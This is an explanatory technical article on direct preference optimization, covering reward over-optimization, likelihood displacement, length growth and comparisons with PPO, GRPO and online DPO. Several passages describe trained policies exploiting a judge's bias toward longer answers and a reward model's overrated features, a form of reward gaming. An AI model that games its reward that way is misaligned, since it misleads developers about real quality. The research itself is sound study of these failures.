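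Adding preference data therefore increases the room for optimization slowly. As the number of comparisons, M, goes from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6. So five hundred times the data would roughly double the useful KL budget and raise the best possible gain by about 40%.

For the test, Aouad and colleagues labelled the pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then used the small models to select among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. They only selected or reweighted existing answers and trained no policy, so the rule about budgets is still a conjecture for DPO.

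### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its loss constrains only the answers in the dataset, and only relative to each other.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The dataset contains two contradictory judgements: one prefers y₁ to y₂, and the other prefers y₂ to y₁. If m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the total loss is

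$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1.39. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. Then m is zero whenever the policy makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this condition, and so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). So, in the limit, do (0, 0, 1), which describe a policy that always gives the one answer nobody has judged. (At exactly zero the log-ratios are undefined, but the policy can come as close as it likes without any change in the loss.)

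An explicit KL penalty would distinguish these policies. Their divergences from the reference policy are 0.41 nats for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.10 nats for (0, 0, 1). The reference policy itself would have the same loss and a divergence of zero. DPO derives its loss from an objective with a KL penalty, but with so few comparisons the loss no longer enforces that penalty.

The contradiction in the example is there only to give the loss a finite minimum. For any pair, lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change the margin, and the freed probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

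The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem where each sequence is a few choices among three options. They fine-tuned it on one sequence and then trained it to prefer that sequence to another. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences absent from the data.

### Where the lost probability goes

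Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO often makes chosen answers less likely. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues suspected that this drop comes from pairs whose two answers have nearly the same wording. They proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when a chosen answer's probability falls below its value under the reference policy.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the probability of the preferred answer likelihood displacement, and demonstrates it in the simplest case, with one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.99. DPO training to prefer "Yes" to "No" then lowered this to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that gained most were variants such as "yes", so this did little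 harm. But when OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector and scores each token by taking the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

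As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the vector for "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, −1). Adding this to the text's vector changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, "No" by −0.2 and "Yes" by +0.2. "No" has risen relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. The subtraction mostly cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and what remains points slightly toward "Yes". A real training step also changes the tokens' own vectors, which this example ignores.

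The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. The model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers. Since the model already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and another model picked the better refusal. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For the smaller Gemma 2B, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

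The researchers devised a measure called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) to find the pairs responsible. It adds up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. Groups of pairs with higher scores consistently caused larger drops in the probability of chosen answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the drops.

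Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which raises the chosen answer's probability directly, prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again with larger shares. The drawback of this filtering is that it discards at least 85% of the data. Filtering also matters for repeated training, because a model that already behaves fairly well tends to write two similar answers to the same prompt.

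A falling probability is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio on them is then approximately

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which can only be zero or negative. Any movement away from the reference policy makes the chosen answers less likely on average. In their experiments, win rates first rose as this quantity fell and declined only after it had fallen a long way. Razin and colleagues likewise note that DPO's success on general instructions suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The danger is greatest when the two answers are alike in the very quality that the developer wants to strengthen.

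### When β stops restraining the policy

A larger β should keep the policy near the reference policy, but this protection weakens as preferences approach certainty. At β = 0.1, the 73% preference in the earlier example required a shift of 10 nats. A 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6 and requires a shift of 46 nats, and a 99.9% preference implies a gap of 6.9 and requires 69 nats. A larger β reduces these shifts in proportion. But if the judge always picks the same answer, the gap is infinite, and the exact solution gives the other answer zero probability at any β. Any pair with only one recorded judgement looks like such a case when taken by itself.

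Azar and colleagues made this argument when they proposed IPO in 2023. Their objective is to raise the probability of winning a comparison, without first converting that probability into a Bradley–Terry reward. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the Bradley–Terry reward but only 0.009 to the probability, so near-certain preferences lose their extreme pull. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the resulting loss as

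$$\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2} \right)^2$$

The loss reaches zero when the difference between the two log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5, even for a unanimous preference. The earlier table uses a target of 1 instead of ½, which only rescales β. In a small synthetic problem described in the survey, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. This is consistent with the Reddit experiments, where IPO moved less and declined less.

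IPO still depends only on the difference between two answers. It put probability on unseen sequences in the toy experiment and produced likelihood displacement in tests by Razin and colleagues. Its restraint may also reduce performance. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6% with IPO and 40.3% with DPO.

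*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), the source of these figures, introduces ε-DPO, which instead lets β vary from pair to pair. The method estimates how strongly the model would favour the chosen answer if β were slightly smaller or slightly larger, by combining the token scores of the current policy and the reference policy, which DPO computes anyway. If the preference would become steadily clearer as β shrinks, the method uses the smaller value for that pair. If it would become clearer as β grows, the method uses the larger one. The average β over the batch then becomes the starting value for the next step.

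On the same benchmark and model, ε-DPO reached 46.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it also had higher win rates at a given KL divergence than TR-DPO, an earlier method that regularly moves the reference policy toward the current one. TR-DPO had the higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate before adjusting for length, about 47% against 44.9%, but the lower one after, which suggests its answers were longer.

The gain came from getting more improvement out of the same amount of KL divergence. Larger adjustments to β made the divergence grow faster, so ε-DPO does not stop the policy from moving too far. It also does not fix the underdetermined loss, because a margin of zero stays zero whatever β it is multiplied by.

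### Answers that grow longer

Length was the first stylistic feature in which researchers measured this kind of drift in DPO. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7; in the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia 2.8B models trained on each dataset wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

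The preference data favored answers only a few tokens longer, but the trained models wrote dozens more tokens. To find out how this happened, the researchers examined the implicit reward. It had little or no relation to length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained models wrote. The bias appeared only in text unlike the original pairs, so checking the reward on those pairs would have missed it.

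Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the log-ratio of newly generated answers much better for the model with 1 billion parameters than for the two larger models. The relation was also stronger in runs that stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference policy, first learns the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. If so, reliance on length would be an early effect of DPO as well as a side effect of too much training.

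The timing in the dialogue experiment supports that reading. Within the first tenth of an epoch, Park and colleagues' model was writing answers almost twice as long as before. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, and further training increased only length and KL divergence. They explain the early peak seen in 2023 the same way, arguing that DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler differences.

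Their repair subtracts α from the reward for every token, where α is a small constant. Carrying this through the DPO derivation adds one term to the margin inside the loss:

$$\alpha |y^+| - \alpha |y^-|$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5, so the pair's initial weight in training falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Pairs whose chosen answer is shorter therefore count for more.

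Models trained this way wrote answers only slightly longer than those of the fine-tuned starting model. In the dialogue task, their win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended above that of ordinary DPO, with almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence, even though GPT-4 favours long answers. On the Reddit data, however, Rafailov and colleagues found that the penalty did not prevent over-optimization and might have made it worse. In part of the KL range, the penalized model won less often than the ordinary one. The method also requires the developer to know which feature is growing and be able to measure it, which is harder for an enthusiastic tone than for length.

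A related fix divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer. DPO sums the log-ratio over tokens, so long answers can produce larger implicit rewards, whether positive or negative. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the change on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with a wide range of settings. At its best setting, the length-normalized version wrote answers 15.9% shorter than those of the best DPO model, about 101 tokens instead of 120. Its KL divergence was 26% lower, and its quality score was nearly the same. The difference in length shrank at less successful settings. Among the best quarter of runs, the normalized models produced more of the very longest answers than DPO did.

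### Preferences that conflict with a scored constraint

A developer can score properties such as length, correctness and safety separately from the judge's preference. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, November 2026) calls a pair a conflict pair if the chosen answer does worse on such a score than the rejected one. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the chosen answer is the longer one in 57% of pairs. Those are the conflict pairs if the developer wants short answers.

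Liu and Yan derive a test that a developer can run before training. For length, the developer adds up the tokens or characters by which chosen answers are shorter than rejected ones, then divides by the total by which they are longer in other pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will lengthen the text, while a ratio of 1 or more predicts that the pairs with shorter chosen answers will offset this effect. HelpSteer2's ratio is 0.71. Since the ratio is below 1 exactly when chosen answers are longer on average, comparing average lengths gives the same yes-or-no prediction. The prediction was right for all six datasets they tried, though it rests on an approximation that holds best at the start of training.

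Their method, CoDPO, reduces the weight of the most severe conflicts until the average weight of all conflict pairs equals this ratio, here 0.71. During training it also shifts the margin in the same way as Park and colleagues' length penalty, and strengthens the shift whenever the measured cost rises. On HelpSteer2, the simpler approach of removing every conflict pair kept only about a third of DPO's improvement in favouring the chosen answers.

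With Qwen2.5 7B on HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO raised the expected length by 59 characters and CoDPO raised it by 18.7. The same paper reports an increase of only 20 characters for ordinary DPO in another experiment on this dataset, so the size of CoDPO's benefit is uncertain. On three sets of questions with right and wrong answers, CoDPO reduced the shift toward wrong answers but did not eliminate it. For arithmetic word problems, the expected error rate rose by 8.2 percentage points with CoDPO, compared with 12.9 with ordinary DPO.

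Liu and Yan calculated all these changes from the two answers already in each pair, weighting each answer by how likely the model was to write it. A model could pass this test and still write new answers far longer than either of those two. Park and colleagues found the growth in length in newly written answers.

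## How DPO differs from training against a reward model

DPO trains only on recorded pairs of answers, while RLHF with a reward model scores new answers throughout training. DPO can therefore double the length of a model's answers without ever processing one of the longer answers. In theory, the two methods lead to the same model if the data are unlimited, the optimization is exact, and the policy can represent any distribution. The mathematical review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes the last condition. Real training meets none of the three, so the methods differ in four ways.

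| | Reward-model RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the preference pairs teach | A separate network that can score any answer | An implicit reward inside the policy |
| Answers that train the policy | New ones from the current policy | The two answers in each recorded pair |
| KL penalty | Measured on new answers | Implied by the loss, on recorded answers only |
| What developers can check and correct | The reward model, before and during training | The pairs beforehand, the finished policy afterwards |

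Developers can also combine the two methods. In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model or another judge labels them, and the policy is trained on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. Comparing online DPO with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of using new answers, while comparing it with reinforcement learning on the same kind of answers isolates the effect of the loss.

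### An explicit score and an implicit one

A reward model scores an answer as a whole, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens and comes from the same network that generates the text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward using the same data, loss and starting model. The implicit reward tended to generalize worse, especially to unfamiliar answers, because it relied more on superficial features of individual tokens. Bullet markers and stock phrases are such features, so the finding suggests that DPO may learn a judge's stylistic preferences more readily than the judge's reasons for preferring an answer.

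Developers can also test a separate reward model before they use it, by checking its choices on known pairs or having it pick the best of several answers. If they find a fault, they can retrain the reward model, clip its scores or subtract a penalty for length, then train a new policy against the corrected version. DPO's implicit reward is just as easy to compute, from the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference policy, but correcting it means changing the policy itself, which developers do in practice by editing the preference pairs and training again. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DPO may inherit any bias in those pairs.

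A reward model that scores better when tested in advance does not always lead to a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on a mixture of datasets and another on a single dataset. The first scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank known pairs correctly, and the second scored 61.0. Yet the policy trained against the first reward model did slightly worse, averaging 61.6 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained against the second.

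### The KL penalty on unlabelled answers

Measuring the KL divergence requires new answers from the policy, and DPO generates none. DPO's loss can stay the same while probability moves to an answer that no one has judged, as in the earlier example with three answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can happen even when the implicit reward is almost perfectly accurate on the recorded answers.

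Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C. The judge likes A and B equally, so both should have an implicit reward of zero. If training leaves both at −0.01 and β is 0.1, each answer keeps e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its former probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. If both rewards were −0.05, C would receive 39%.

The KL divergence in this example is infinite because the reference policy never writes C. Real language models give every answer some probability, so their divergence stays finite, though it can become very large.

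Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty keeps the divergence within a fixed limit if the reward model's scores are bounded. Suppose they lie between −R and R. The best policy must do at least as well on the full objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, and it can gain at most 2R in reward. Its own penalty therefore can't exceed 2R, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

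With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. The policy can still over-optimize considerably within this limit, but it cannot move indefinitely toward answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

Song and colleagues used the same argument to compare how much of the space of possible answers the data must cover for each method. DPO needs a reference policy that gives reasonable probability to every answer that any candidate policy might produce, while reinforcement learning needs this only for policies within the KL limit. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that any policy that exact reinforcement learning can reach, using a reward model fitted to the pairs, also minimizes the DPO loss. Some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached this way, so DPO is open to every fault in such a reward model and to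 further faults of its own.

Song and colleagues tested whether the missing penalty matters in practice by adding it back. Their method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the recorded pairs and a KL penalty to new, unlabelled answers. On the Reddit summarization task, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. For a model half that size, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still won less often than PPO had in earlier work, so the missing penalty seems to explain only part of the gap.

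### DPO against PPO

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues tried to explain this discrepancy by comparing DPO with carefully tuned PPO.

In general dialogue, PPO did moderately better than DPO. GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's better in 30%, with the rest tied. Both models started from Llama 2 7B and were trained with Anthropic's dialogue data.

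DPO's safety results depended on how closely the preference pairs matched the model's own writing. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised its rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Xu and colleagues then tried iterated DPO, with a reward model as the judge. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's, scoring −3.0 compared with 1.7 on a scale where zero was the level of an existing safety-trained model.

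DPO did worst on competitive programming. With Code Llama 34B, supervised fine-tuning alone solved 15.2% of the CodeContests test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO, trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. Iterated DPO solved 3.2%. PPO's reward came from running the programs against test cases, so these results are evidence for reinforcement learning with a reliable reward, but they are weak evidence about learned reward models, whose scores can be wrong.

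The same experiments show how easily PPO can fail without the right training setup. On the easiest problems of another programming benchmark, APPS, PPO with small batches scored 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the model it started from. Rescaling the training signal brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%.

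Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap on a wider range of tasks. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, with both methods on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO. PPO's average score was higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. Its largest advantages were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), where Xu and colleagues had also found large gaps. DPO's models were 2.5 points better on truthfulness, and the methods were nearly equal at following instructions.

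The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset added 1.2 points. These figures suggest that a developer choosing between a PPO run and better preference pairs would gain more from the pairs.

### Fresh answers with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the answers they train on, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separated these differences by using the DPO loss throughout.

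One experiment compared ordinary and online DPO on the Reddit summarization task, using Pythia models. In ordinary DPO, the policy trained on the recorded preference pairs. In online DPO, a reward model was first trained on those pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new training pair. Both methods used the same settings and number of training steps. Online DPO produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

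This is puzzling, because all of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the recorded pairs, so labelling new answers with it can't add any. Swamy and colleagues also proved that the two methods should give the same policy under ideal conditions if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

One experiment helps show where online DPO's advantage comes from. The researchers replaced the recorded pairs with summaries written by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from that starting model then did no better than ordinary DPO, since the answers in the dataset were already the model's own. But online DPO still helped when it started from the model that ordinary DPO had produced, whose new answers differed from those in the dataset.

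Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that the order in which a policy trains on pairs matters, as well as their content. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and saved every pair that an online run generated. They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Although both policies trained on the same answers and labels, most of the gap between them remained on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, conversations from Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models), the gap nearly closed. Light shuffling did no harm. Training therefore seems to work best when the pairs come from a policy close to the current one, though not necessarily identical to it.

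Better answers did not make up for reaching the model at the wrong stage of training. When both answers in each pair came from the strong final policy of the online run, the offline model improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model generally worked better. The gap between offline and online training narrowed slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

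The same study shows why the offline training statistics can mislead. Policies trained offline ranked about 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly. Policies trained online ranked only about half correctly, no better than chance, yet wrote better answers. The pairs keep changing in online training, so the policy doesn't have to classify a fixed set well. It only has to shift probability from the worse to the better of its current answers.

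Swamy and colleagues think the remaining advantage exists because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model needs to learn only what makes a summary good, which may be a fairly simple rule. Ordinary DPO has to learn directly how to write such summaries, and many policies fit the preference pairs without following any simple rule. Training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that follow one. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. They also tested several rival explanations, and found, for example, that using a larger set of prompts barely helped. The results fit their own explanation, but they tested it only on summarization with small models, and it may not apply where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

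### DPO against GRPO

By 2025, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) had replaced PPO as the usual alternative to DPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes each more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with DPO, varying how recent a version of the model generated the training answers.

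Training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline DPO, this original model wrote all the answers. In online DPO, the latest version of the model wrote the answers at every step. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the model wrote the answers, and this copy was updated only once every few steps. For general requests, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution.

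| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model as judge, in this case GPT-4 Turbo for the first and GPT-4o for the second. Moving from offline to online DPO, with the same loss and the same source of labels, added 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing the DPO loss with GRPO lowered one score by 8 points and raised the other by 4. In mathematics, updating the copy of the model that writes the answers once every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Most of the benefit thus came from refreshing the answers, and occasional refreshes provided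 much of it.

However, fresh answers do not correct a reward model's faults. In the runs on general requests, answers tended to grow longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. Accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0% when the model trained online on general requests alone. It was 57.3% when the model trained on both kinds of task together.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO's loss with 19 alternatives by training Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. The best scored 4.1 points higher, but the study ran each loss only five times and applied a strict correction for multiple tests, so it could have missed moderate gains. SimPO, which drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over an answer's length, scored 11.5 points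 lower than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points higher at 7 billion.

A version of GRPO reached 58.0% on the same problems at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 49.1% for DPO. The two methods differ in their loss as well as in the freshness of the answers they train on. The advantage disappeared on harder mathematics, where all five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that the choice of method mattered mainly for producing answers in the expected format, and much less for reasoning.

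Two other studies disagree about whether online DPO works better than offline DPO. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, scoring each prediction by its similarity to the known structure, where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 scored predictions, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of scored predictions. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the starting model within 200 steps and kept its gain, while online DPO with the same reward model fluctuated around the starting level.

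*CroCo* attributes the failure of online training to a feedback loop, in which the policy produces more of whatever the reward model overrates and keeps being rewarded for it. The loop can't form with offline pairs, because the reward model labels one fixed set of answers. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a ready-made reward model and gained a great deal from fresh answers, so using an outside reward model isn't enough to make online training fail. Whether online training works probably depends on how well the reward model judges the policy's text as it changes.

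### Cheap training and unlabelled prompts

The main practical reason to use DPO is that it costs less than training against a reward model. The model doesn't have to generate answers during training, a step that Ivison and colleagues note is usually slow. Developers can cheaply rerun DPO with a different β or a cleaned dataset, and in the Tülu experiments it scored less than a point below PPO on average. Because the preference pairs don't change during training, developers can also read the exact text that the model learned from.

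Online DPO gives up part of this advantage, but each training step still needs only two answers per prompt, while GRPO trains on a whole group. Online DPO can also be unstable, and Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge. In some mathematics runs with a fixed reference policy, the answers became drastically shorter and accuracy fell. Updating the reference policy along with the copy that wrote the answers reduced the risk.

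A reward model's main advantage is that it can score answers to prompts for which no one has collected preferences. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on 20,000 prompts from different sources and scored the generated answers with reward models of different sizes. When the prompts came from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the reward model had 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. Ordinary DPO would have needed new labelled pairs to use these prompts.

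The benefit depends on how well the reward model handles unfamiliar material. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset gave worse mathematics results with the mathematical prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the average over all 11 benchmarks, even with the larger reward model.

### DPO in current training pipelines

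Developers now often use DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In this order, DPO can shape tone and clarity before reinforcement learning is used mainly to improve correctness.

In a talk on 20 November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) described how these recipes have changed. The three stages of InstructGPT were standard in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the developers of Llama 3 and Tülu 3 added more stages, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers came into use. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process.

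By 2026, several developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain, then combining the specialists into one model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this approach, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. A single student model writes its own answers, and the specialists act as teachers, guiding its training on those answers. Developers still train the teachers with older kinds of recipes, which could include DPO, though Lambert does not say how many developers use it there.

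Reinforcement learning now takes far more computing power than these older methods did. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after pretraining took 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 and 55% by late 2026. Some of that power runs language models that grade answers no program can check, so those models' preferences shape the text even when the developers do not use DPO.

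DPO also appears in Lambert's diagram of a modern pipeline, inside a loop that runs for several rounds. In each round, developers train on newly scored answers with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best answers for further fine-tuning.

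## Using DPO to set a model's style on purpose

To teach a style with DPO, a developer builds pairs of answers to the same prompt that have similar content but differ in tone, length, persona or phrasing, and labels the answer in the wanted style as chosen. The pairs can come from a person editing a model's draft, a model rewriting an answer in another tone, or two models answering the same prompt under different instructions. The DPO loss depends only on the two texts and the label, not on which difference the developer intended, so the model also learns whatever else separates chosen from rejected answers.

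### Features nobody asked for

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs to teach a warmer tone. In 60 of them, only the chosen answer has bullet points. In 20, only the rejected answer has them, and in the last 20 neither does. The pairs without bullets reveal nothing about bullets, because a bonus for bullets would not change their margins. In the other 80, the bulleted answer wins 60 times, or 75%. Taking bullets by themselves, the Bradley–Terry reward b that fits this record satisfies σ(b) = 0.75, so

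$$b = \ln\frac{60}{20} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

The data imply a substantial reward for bullets, even though nobody asked for them. By the earlier rule for features, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by 3^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 9, which raises the share of bulleted answers from 10% to 50%. At β = 0.1 it is about 59,000, which would put bullets in nearly every answer, though real training usually stops well short of that.

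The pairs may not show whether the judge liked the bullets. If the bulleted answer was also the warmer one in all 80 pairs, a reward of 1.1 for bullets and none for warmth fits the choices exactly as well as the reverse, or as 0.55 for each. What the model learns depends on which feature it picks up most easily. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards rely heavily on superficial features of tokens, so the model may give bullets more of the reward than the judge's preferences justify.

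A developer can balance only the features they think to count, but balancing those is simple. Dropping 40 of the 60 pairs with bullets only in the chosen answer leaves 20 pairs on each side and brings the implied reward for bullets to zero, but it discards 40% of the data. Rewriting the answers so that both have bullets, or neither does, keeps all the pairs.

Breuch and Ferreira's Stanford student project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (2025), shows how hard it is to interpret results when the paired answers differ in more than tone. The students had Gemma 3 12B write new chosen answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive tone, but kept the original rejected answers, so every pair differed in author as well as tone. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on each set. In accuracy rankings of six models, the supervised starting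 model beat the others 78% of the time, the persuasive version 68%, the sycophantic one 40% and the authoritative one 30%. The tone, the change of author or the very low β of 0.0075 could each have caused the lower win rates. Having Gemma also rewrite the rejected answers in a neutral tone would have removed the difference in author.

### Feedback in a teacher's style

In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected style preferences during ordinary grading. Teaching assistants in a university probability course saw two suggested comments on each student's answer, one from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and one from GPT-4o. When a teaching assistant used a suggestion unchanged, it became the chosen comment and the other suggestion became the rejected one. When a teaching assistant edited a suggestion or wrote a new comment, that text became the chosen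 comment in two pairs, each with one of the original suggestions as the rejected comment. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model with DPO on about 1,400 examples and used the new version for the next assignment.

These pairs reflect the staff's terminology and manner, but most of them also contrast a person's writing with a model's. On the first assignment, assistants wrote 71% of the comments themselves. Each of those comments produced two pairs, while an accepted suggestion produced one, so about five pairs in six had a human-written chosen answer and a machine-written rejected one.

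In a blind test, ten current and former members of the course staff preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%. In the remaining 3%, they considered neither suitable for students. On a five-point scale for insight, the DPO comments averaged 3.13, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for a model fine-tuned only on comments from earlier terms. Evaluators who preferred the DPO comments mentioned their specific advice and encouragement, while those who preferred GPT-4o's found the DPO comments sometimes wordy or awkward.

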